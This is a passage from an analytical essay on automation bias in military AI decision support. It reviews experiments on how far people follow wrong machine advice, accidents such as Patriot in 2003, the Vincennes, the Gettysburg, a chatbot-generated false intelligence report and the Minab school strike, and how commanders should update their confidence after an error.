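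The cadets were much better at the task, answering 77 per cent of practice questions correctly against 52 per cent for the civilians, so the raw comparison partly reflects skill at identifying aircraft. The statistical model controlled for practice scores and AI background, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remains unexplained. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training is responsible but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots were common, and more than half of the invited cadets did not complete it.

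Wrong advice could mislead only someone who had started with the right answer. If both groups did as well in the easier rounds as they had during practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and civilians about 35 per cent. The true difference between the groups may therefore be larger than the published one.

A second finding, that officers often reject good advice, would be more worrying for armed forces, but the evidence for it is weak. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. They call this algorithm aversion, though they don't limit the term to people who abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. But the cadet figure may mostly reflect agreement with the AI. It is based on 516 trials, about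 the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Roughly half of that advice, in some 258 trials, would have been correct, and cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 trials of this kind. Since cadets usually identified the aircraft correctly by themselves, the AI had probably agreed with them in most of the 229, so they had nothing to change.

### A robot that was guessing

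Unlike the aircraft spotters in the easier rounds, who could look again at the picture, participants in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) had to identify targets from memory. Before starting, they were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight greyscale pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which kind it had carried. A robot then gave its own opinion, which disagreed with the participant's in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

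The first experiment had 135 participants from a university and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 66.7 per cent in the second. Their initial answers had been right 72.1 per cent of the time in the first and 65.0 per cent in the second. When the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 and 41.3 per cent of the time, respectively, so they would have done much better by ignoring it.

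The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Making it look and act more human had only a small effect in the second experiment, where a machine that showed its opinion in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanoid with gestures and facial expressions. People's initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who changed their minds had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not.

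It would have been difficult for participants to work out in only 12 rounds that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues think its frequent disagreement might have told them. Even a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would disagree in about 30 per cent of rounds with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time, if their errors were independent. In about one in eight sets of 12 rounds, they would disagree at least six times. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had little basis for judging the robot except their impression that it was clever. In the second experiment they rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

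The robot's agreement also had an effect, making people who kept their answer about 16 points more confident even though the agreement contained no information. In a headquarters, an officer who has privately identified a target and then sees software mark the same one may feel that two sources have confirmed it, but only one has if the software is no better than the robot.

The researchers stress that their task does not resemble military procedures for finding targets. None of their results came from soldiers working under rules of engagement who could ask an intelligence officer or make a second pass. The experiments most closely resemble the situation of an officer who has glimpsed something, can't see it again and is getting confident advice from a machine.

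### Asking an assistant that is wrong

In both tasks, participants received advice whether or not they wanted it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) let people choose whether to consult a chatbot. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked through reasoning problems based on a test in which the intuitive answer tends to be wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly.

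Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after it had led them into an error. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of constructing one. It was more common among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed hard thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence.

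The second experiment added time pressure. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in the Stanford student newspaper (Gupta, 2026), reports that users in the Wharton research followed wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and that a 30-second limit roughly tripled their odds of following a wrong answer rather than overriding it. If three in four people follow a wrong answer, tripling the odds from three to one to nine to one raises that share only to nine in ten.

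Shaw and Nave themselves report, more cautiously, that time pressure generally lowered performance, that a correct chatbot made up for some of the loss, and that a faulty one reduced accuracy with or without time pressure. So a rushed person gains more from a good assistant but is just as vulnerable to a bad one. Armed forces buy decision-support software largely because they expect to be short of time, so its accuracy in the conditions where they use it matters more.

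In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each problem whether they were right. This reduced the surrender somewhat but did not end it. An officer has far stronger reasons to be careful than a volunteer earning a small bonus, but often gets much less feedback.

People seem to learn little about a system's reliability from using it without feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin marks that might be cancerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants' judgements of the program did not move closer to its real performance as they saw more assessments. Nobody told the participants the true diagnoses, so they had only the program's own scores and diagrams to learn from. Officers who use target-recognition software for months but seldom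 find out what the marked vehicles really were could be in a similar position.

### Why the figures differ so much

How often people follow a wrong machine varies from 8 per cent of the time among West Point cadets to about 75 per cent in Gupta's account of the Wharton research. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated advice 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when it is demonstrably wrong, but the experiments give little reason to believe in any general range.

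The rates differ partly because the studies count differently. Horowitz and Kahn's switching rate of 20 to 25 per cent covers every round with AI advice, including rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. With two possible answers and advice that is right at random, the algorithm would agree about half the time. If hardly anyone switches after agreement, as Holbrook and colleagues observed, then participants switched in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of disagreements. That is not so far below the 58 and 67 per cent in Holbrook's experiments.

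The rest seems to depend mostly on whether people could check the advice. Cadets who could compare the wing and tail with a guide seldom followed bad advice, while most of Holbrook's participants, who had only a fading memory of a symbol, did follow it. If this is right, an officer who can zoom in on the vehicle or call the unit that reported it is much less prone to automation bias than the same officer with only a mark on a map, whatever the officer's character or training. The experiments differed in many other ways, however, so this explanation is only plausible.

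### What soldiers say about AI

In surveys, soldiers and cadets don't sound inclined to defer to a robot. Kahn and colleagues asked civilians and cadets whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans. Among civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets, those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more inclined to think AI dangerous, although they were more excited about it and saw more good uses for it. Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko, partly with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, found a similar mixture. As Kahn and colleagues summarise them, some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how armed forces should use and oversee it.

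The distrust is stronger when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, one participant wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness. He only sees the end goal." Another considered it useful for intelligence but not for advice. No one advised by the robot reported following it blindly. Those who followed its recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

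These statements are compatible with the experiments, partly because different people took part, but also because survey respondents judge AI in general, while participants in an experiment judge one blurred picture under time pressure. At that moment, their opinion of AI matters less than how it compares with their confidence in their own judgement. An officer who thinks a program is wrong three times in ten would be unlikely to say in a survey that she trusts it. But if she gives herself only a 55 per cent chance of being right about a particular image, and the program disagrees with her, she should conclude that the program has about a 66 per cent chance of being right, so she can follow it repeatedly without trusting it much.

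People may also misjudge why they changed their minds. The participants who credited their own reasoning may have been right, since they could have reached the same conclusion alone. Or they may have heard the robot's recommendation first and found reasons for it afterwards. Their written answers don't show which happened, and an officer's account of why he approved a target would have the same weakness.

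Attitudes toward AI sometimes predict how much people rely on it. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI surrendered to it more, and Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot more if they thought it was intelligent. But in the West Point comparison, general beliefs about AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A commander who wants to know how much a staff relies on its software would learn more from watching the staff work, or from an exercise in which some of the software's answers are wrong, than from a questionnaire.

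### Good enough to stop watching

All these experiments gave people an aid that was often wrong. The military would probably soon stop using software that performed so badly. Pfaff, citing Zerilli and colleagues, worries about good software, because AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. An operator who has checked 2,000 marks and found two errors will check the next one less carefully.

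There is evidence for the lapse in attention. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. In War on the Rocks' *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, two serving American officers and a researcher note that drivers pay much less attention to the road once they switch on an autopilot that still requires them to watch it.

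Less attention does not necessarily mean more danger, because a better system also makes fewer errors for its supervisor to catch. Suppose software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and an alert operator catches four-fifths of its errors. One case in 100 then ends in an uncaught error. An improved version is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, but the operator has relaxed and catches only a third of the errors. Uncaught errors rise to 1.3 cases in 100, so the better software has made the team worse. If the developers reduce the error rate to half a per cent, the team will have half as many uncaught errors as at the start, even if the operator catches none of them.

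Zerilli and colleagues' claim therefore holds only within a range of error rates, which in this example runs from 1 to 5 per cent. Software in that range is accurate enough for people to stop checking it, but it makes more errors than used to get past the old software and an alert operator combined. Below 1 per cent, the new software lets through fewer errors than that pair did, even if nobody checks it. "Most dangerous when it is most reliable" is too strong as a general rule, but armed forces may well spend years using systems within the dangerous range.

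The half-per-cent system is safe without supervision only while conditions stay the same. If it meets a new kind of camouflage and its error rate jumps to 20 per cent, an operator who has seen no mistakes for months would struggle to notice. Its average error rate over the whole campaign might still look excellent. The detector in the two valleys has a similar problem, because someone has to notice that the unit has moved from one valley to the other before anyone can adjust how much they rely on it.

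According to CSET, people also tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much in high-stress situations, when conditions are likely to be changing fastest. But stress does not always have this effect. The crew of the Vincennes were under extreme stress when they made the opposite mistake and trusted the machine too little.

### Reliance by order

Participants in an experiment decide for themselves how far to rely on an aid, whereas in an army, rules and staffing determine much of this before an operator starts work. Horowitz and Kahn mention Patriot missile crews in 2003, whose established practice of defaulting to automatic settings contributed to accidents that killed three people.

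Lavender, a program that Israel's military has used in Gaza, is the most disputed case. It searches large databases of suspected combatants and helps generate recommendations for targets. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike, which would leave almost no chance of catching the program's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a 2024 Washington Post article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think those reports were probably wrong. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They make this point in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy, which one newspaper's reporting is not enough to settle.

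The two accounts differ on where the error occurred. If operators approved names in seconds without looking at other evidence, they were showing automation bias or did not have time to check. If commanders set a low threshold, an operator could examine every name as the rules required and still approve many people who were not combatants.

In an invented example, a program with a strict threshold identifies 1,000 people as fighters, and 950 of them are. With a looser threshold it identifies 3,000, of whom 2,400 are fighters. The share of correct identifications falls from 95 to 80 per cent, which a commander under pressure for more targets might accept. But the number of people wrongly identified rises from 50 to 600, and more than one in four of the 2,000 additional identifications is wrong. An operator who knows only the overall 80 per cent figure will rely too much on the additional identifications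 and too little on the original 1,000.

Both accounts of Lavender could also be partly true. The looser the threshold, the more errors a list contains and the more it matters whether anyone has time to look for them. That time may be the first thing lost when software makes a headquarters faster. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. Someone who handles 100 times as many targets can check each one as thoroughly as before only if the software does 99 per cent of the work and adds no errors of its own.

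Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and in that case they would blame the organisation rather than the operator's bias. Their 8.3 per cent figure from West Point came from cadets who were free to say no. It doesn't show what a lieutenant would do if the rules, the length of the list and a waiting colonel all made it harder to say no.

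## Finding out what went wrong in a bad call

When a lieutenant under that kind of pressure approves a wrong target, his colonel has to decide how much to keep relying on the software that proposed it. That depends on what failed. The software may have misread a clear picture or correctly read an outdated one. The lieutenant may have misunderstood the screen, or the rules may have left him no time to look at it. Only some of these failures are reasons to rely on the software less, and a few are reasons to rely on it more.

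Suppose the squadron commander knew that the uncrewed jet had hit a friendly recovery truck, but not why. Investigators could trace the attack to at least six kinds of cause.

| What failed | What investigators might find | Reason to doubt the recognition software? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Ice on the lens blurred the truck's outline | Only when the lens ices up |
| Model or rules | The software confuses cranes with launch rails | Yes, in every copy |
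| Display | The software reported a recovery truck, but the screen showed only "vehicle, arm raised" | No |
| Operator | The screen showed a recovery truck, and the operator misread it | No |
| Procedure | Nobody passed on that friendly trucks were working in the valley | Not by itself |
| Use outside its purpose | The unit used software built for open desert in a crowded repair depot | Only for tasks like that one |

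A commander who grounds the jet in all six cases gives up a working system in at least two of them, and the same operator or bad screen will cause trouble with its replacement. Real accidents are also messier than the cases in the table, because several things usually fail together.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In 2003 its computer followed rules that engineers had written, without machine learning. Early on 23 March that year, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked an object coming down towards it. The computer classified the object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to its base, and both men aboard died.

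The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, described failures at almost every point. Engineers had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the battery's coded radio query automatically but did not, probably because it had failed without warning the aircraft's crew. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

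The crew had followed their rules for self-defence, so "operator error" describes the failure poorly. Engineers could have seen the problem with the criteria before the war, and the crew might have seen the mistake if they had been in contact with units that knew a Tornado was returning.

Commanders restricted the system after the accident. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units began to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a Patriot computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, perhaps because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to ready but gave no order to fire. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched two missiles, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

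Commanders could hardly have waited for the British findings, which came out more than a year later. But they restricted Patriot without knowing which part of it to rely on less. The restriction did not address false tracks or the automatic setting, and it protected aircraft only until someone lifted it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It judged that Patriot had certainly destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged and had probably destroyed the ninth. It also found three weaknesses: the radio query system performed very poorly, Patriot units and other forces shared too little information about the airspace, and Patriot's way of operating suited a different kind of war. Designers had built a largely automatic system for heavy missile attacks, and crews had learned to trust its software. In Iraq,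 the enemy fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in 30 days. The 60 or so Patriot units there could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a remarkably good computer that misclassified one observation in a million would be expected to produce two false targets in two million observations.

The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It was also puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the radio query system, even though exercises had exposed the same fault many times before the war.

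John Hawley, a psychologist who worked for the US Army, studied why the crews had trusted the automation so uncritically. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blames designers and commanders for automating tasks without considering the effect on the people left in charge. He also blames training that consisted of rehearsed drills. A crew that has only practised drills knows how to carry out an engagement but has little basis for questioning one. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. If he is right, putting a person in front of the screen and telling them to be more sceptical achieves very little unless they also know what a false alarm looks like.

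The right lesson for crews was therefore to trust Patriot less when it identified a lone object among thousands of friendly aircraft as a missile. But it had done very well against real ballistic missiles, which leave little time to deliberate, and a commander who demanded the same doubt there might have let one through.

### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

In 1988, better use of the data recorded by the USS Vincennes's combat system could have saved Iran Air Flight 655. The cruiser's system, Aegis, tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Like Patriot, it ran on rules that people had written, with no machine learning. On 3 July, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down, killing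 all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared what the crew had reported with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed steadily at a normal speed for an airliner and sent a transponder code of a kind civilian aircraft use. But in the ship's combat information centre, a sailor had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others had called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes to decide, and he relied on what his crew told him.

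Aegis had recorded data that fitted an airliner, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate the system's role when they write that it had identified the aircraft as an airliner. The F-14 code also reached the crew through a machine. To read a transponder, a sailor had to set a distance by hand. He had apparently left it set to the airport's distance after the airliner flew on, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

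Fogarty attributed the reports of a descent to stress and to what he called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. The displays made this easier because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. A sailor had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier ones to tell whether the aircraft was going up or down.

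*Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (2001), by Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, describes another possible cause. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, each gave the airliner a track number. The linked computers kept the Sides's number and later gave the Vincennes's number to a US Navy aircraft far away, which was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the mistake was partly due to the system reusing track numbers, rather than to stress distorting how someone read the data, and preventing it is more a job for software engineers than for psychologists.

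At least two people came close to seeing the mistake. Someone on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain of the Sides, who was also watching it, judged that it was not a threat. Fogarty recommended changing how Aegis displayed altitude, and the Navy later began a research programme on how teams make tactical decisions under stress.

Captain Rogers needed to rely more on the recorded altitude and less on a code that a sailor had obtained with the wrong setting. Both came from the ship's equipment, so "trust the machine more" would have been only roughly the right lesson. This would have been easiest if he had been able to see the altitude himself.

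Another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 as they returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The other jet escaped. The cruiser had been defending the carrier's strike group against drones and missiles launched from Yemen, and its crew mistook the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given the information he had. It criticised the watch team for not challenging him firmly enough and the strike group for giving the cruiser too few chances to train with the carrier and its aircraft. The crew also had degraded means of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

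This accident seems to combine the other two. As in Kuwait, the ship could not reliably identify friendly aircraft, and as in the Strait of Hormuz, people who expected an attack believed they saw one. The Navy's explanation did not involve machine learning. Changing how much the crew trusted Aegis as a whole would have helped little, because they needed working identification equipment and enough practice with the carrier to know when its jets were returning to land. People elsewhere in the group knew that the jets were friendly, but this information did not change the decision in the cruiser's combat information centre in time.

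### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The most recent of the three main cases did involve machine learning. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

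Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret communications intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it.

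All of this rests on CNN's unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command commented, and CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The accounts also differ on how the chatbot got the intercepts, which matters for diagnosis. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave them to the chatbot. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account, the chatbot drew on intercepts already in government databases. If the analyst chose the intercepts, that choice may have pointed the chatbot towards a weapons programme. If the chatbot found them, it may have matched the ship with intercepts about something else, and the analyst may never have read them.

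Either way, the model produced a false statement, so trusting it less was clearly part of the right lesson. But a false answer on an analyst's screen does no damage until someone acts on it, and the analyst was best placed to catch the mistake by going back to the manifest and the intercepts. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that nobody has made public what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. Staying silent about a known error would be a disciplinary matter, but an analyst who missed it may have needed training or more time. Știrile ProTV reports that some senior intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that several sources thought younger analysts were more inclined to accept the tools' output.

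The accounts also leave out what made officials look again, which an investigator should examine as closely as the chatbot. If a routine check before any boarding exposed the mistake, the procedure worked, though alarmingly late. If the mistake came to light only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report could get through.

Neither the Pentagon nor the command has announced any change as a result. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had set out a strategy to give the department's three million people advanced AI tools, and TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. Analysts and officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs the use of such tools, according to The Indian Express. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark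 Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. It adds that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures they describe.

### How a claim loses its origin

The officers preparing to board the ship had no chance to decide how far to trust a chatbot, because they did not know they were relying on one. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* says that officials treated the report as regular intelligence. It had the format of regular intelligence, which leads officers to assume that an analyst has read the sources, weighed them against each other and chosen words such as "probably" with care. The second use of AI produced that format without the analyst's work.

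The report also combined public records and secret intercepts into one statement that both pointed to a nuclear cargo, so a reader would reasonably think that each supported the other. But if the chatbot misread the intercept or matched it to the wrong ship, there was no second source. If another headquarters had then quoted the report in its daily summary, an officer could have found the claim in two documents and counted it twice.

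This is hard to notice from a record of results. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of ordinary intelligence reports are right, that only 60 per cent of those built on a chatbot's conclusion are, and that one report in ten is of the second kind. An officer who cannot tell the two kinds apart would find that 87 per cent of all reports are right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6), and could easily miss the fall from 90 per cent. If he did notice it and became a little more suspicious of every report, he would trust the ordinary ones too little and the others still far too much. If each report were labelled, he could treat the two kinds differently from the first day.

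People lost track of where claims came from long before chatbots existed. Before the invasion of Iraq, US agencies circulated about 100 reports based on an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked on mobile germ laboratories. German intelligence officers handled him, and the American analysts who relied on him could not question him. By the time his story reached Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, few of the people repeating it knew how much depended on one man.

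American intelligence agencies require analysts to cite their sources, and a simple extension of those rules would cover this case. A report could record which statements came from a model, which model it was, what the analyst asked and which documents it used, with a link to each. Copies and summaries would have to keep that record. An officer about to order a boarding could then open the intercept and check whether it mentioned a nuclear programme, although the record would not make the chatbot more accurate. The analyst would have to fill in the record honestly, or the software would have to do it automatically, and neither is certain when people move text between systems by hand.

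### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. AI's role is much less certain than the strike itself, though many accounts blame AI.

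The United States has published no official findings. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March, and a Pentagon official said in October that it was ongoing. The Straits Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that senior officials intend to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though other officials say it has been almost complete for months. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not explain how the school became a target.

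Some of the facts do not depend on leaks. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound it had once belonged to. A 2018 picture shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

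The explanation of the error comes mostly from more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises their accounts. The main military intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Some analysts had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming attack then left little time to check targets, and American forces struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

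These accounts are not fully consistent. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared in commercial pictures. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse, or the officials may have failed to recognise a school in it. CNN, as relayed by Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), says that the command ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If so, the problem was more than an unconnected database, because somebody who could have stopped the strike had been told of the doubt.

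The AI in this case was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. Maven includes machine-learning components, and Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that it ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, during the war. According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to point out old or contradictory intelligence, but it did not. Zee News reports that Palantir says it is not responsible for the data in the system or for finding weaknesses in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

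Both statements could be true. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, it did not malfunction, and the staff were using it for something outside its purpose. That is still a serious failure, and somebody should have told them what the system did not check. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* correctly notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The reporting also does not establish that a learned model suggested the school, ranked it or examined a picture of it. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets in the campaign, but the school could have been added to the list directly from the old database. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack.

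The same error can happen without AI. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had been trying to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had the wrong address for it. The databases that should have prevented the attack did not show that the embassy had moved three years earlier, and an intelligence officer's doubts about the target did not reach the right people in time.

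Trusting Maven less would probably not have been enough in Minab. An officer who distrusted the software completely and went back to the main database to check would have read that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guards. Officers needed to trust the record less, given its age. Checking it against a recent picture would not have taken very long. If one person needs half an hour per site, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, which 50 people could finish in ten hours. Maven made the problem harder to see by cutting work that used to take staff hours down to minutes, because someone might have noticed the football pitch during that time.

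A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already found some anomalies, as Zee News reports. This would give the staff something closer to the system they thought they had. It also means relying on Maven more than before, which may be sensible if the cause was a missing check but would be reckless if a learned component misjudged the site. The unpublished report may show which it was. Until then, a commander who uses Maven has to prepare for both possibilities. The simplest safeguard is an ordinary rule, with no learned model, that blocks any target whose record nobody has reviewed for a year.

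### When nobody can find the cause

The British board could identify what was wrong with Patriot's computer because engineers could read its criteria and see that they covered missiles Iraq was never likely to fire, and that a descending Tornado met them. A chatbot has no comparable criteria for engineers to read, so investigators might confirm that it received accurate information about the Chinese ship and gave a false answer, and still not know why.

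If the analyst's questions and documents survive, and the same version of the model is still running, investigators can ask it the same questions again. Suppose the model reports a nuclear cargo in 40 out of 100 attempts with all the documents, in 41 without the public ones, and in only two without a particular intercept. The error then depends largely on that intercept, and further tests might narrow the cause to one ambiguous word. Shaya studied his networks in much the same way, by removing the vehicle from each image and seeing what the network could still do. But investigators would learn only what triggered this mistake. A different word in an intercept about another ship might cause the same error, and they would have to think of that word before they could test it.

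Even this much may be impossible, because the supplier may have replaced the model since the spring or the analyst may not have kept the exchange. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a hundred correct answers would not show what went wrong on the day. The chatbot's own explanation of the error could be as false as the original claim.

Summers argues that AI in targeting differs from earlier military technology because it reaches a judgement faster than anyone can question it or understand the reasoning. He contrasts it with automated air defences, which also fire without human intervention but only within narrow limits that people set in advance. The contrast is fair, though Patriot's limits did not prevent the deaths of the three airmen in 2003. Because the rules were written down, people could find the fault afterwards and correct it.

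People's mistakes can be hard to explain too. Fogarty had recordings and living witnesses, and he still could not establish exactly why sailors reported a descent when the aircraft was climbing. The term "scenario fulfillment" describes their error but does not quite explain it. But the Navy already partly understood how stress affects most crews, so it could train other crews to resist the same mistake without knowing what each sailor had been thinking. Engineers have much less experience of how a new language model goes wrong.

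Investigators can still work by elimination. If the sensors were accurate, the screen was clear, the operator was careful and the procedure was sound, the fault was probably in the model. But the commander would not know how many other answers the same fault affects. If investigators found that the chatbot misreads shipping terms, the commander could stop using it for manifests and keep it for other work. Without that detail, the commander would not know whether to stop using it for manifests, for anything about ships or for all intelligence reports.

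## How one error changes confidence, and how much it should

A commander has to decide how much confidence to keep in a system even without knowing how many other cases a fault affects. Suppose the uncrewed jet had made 200 consecutive correct decisions before it attacked the recovery truck. How far the error should lower the commander's confidence depends on what he or she thinks causes the jet's errors. Two calculations from the same record produce very different results.

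### If errors come at a fixed rate

Suppose the jet has a fixed chance of error that nobody knows, and no decision affects another. Before seeing any decisions, the commander treats every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k errors in n decisions, the estimate is then

estimated error rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 200 correct decisions, this gives an estimated error rate of 1/202, or about 0.5 per cent. One error raises it to 2/203, or about 1 per cent. The estimate has nearly doubled, but the commander now expects only about ten errors in the next thousand decisions instead of five. It would take 201 more correct decisions to bring the estimate back to its earlier level.

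The estimate would be the same if the jet had made its error on the first day and then been right 200 times. Ignoring the order of the decisions is reasonable only if the error rate stays fixed.

### If the error may mean that something has changed

Now suppose the jet has just moved to a valley where the ground and the vehicles differ from those in its record. The commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software is faulty there and gets 20 per cent of its decisions wrong. Otherwise it is sound and gets 1 per cent wrong. Its first decision in the valley is an error. By Bayes' rule,

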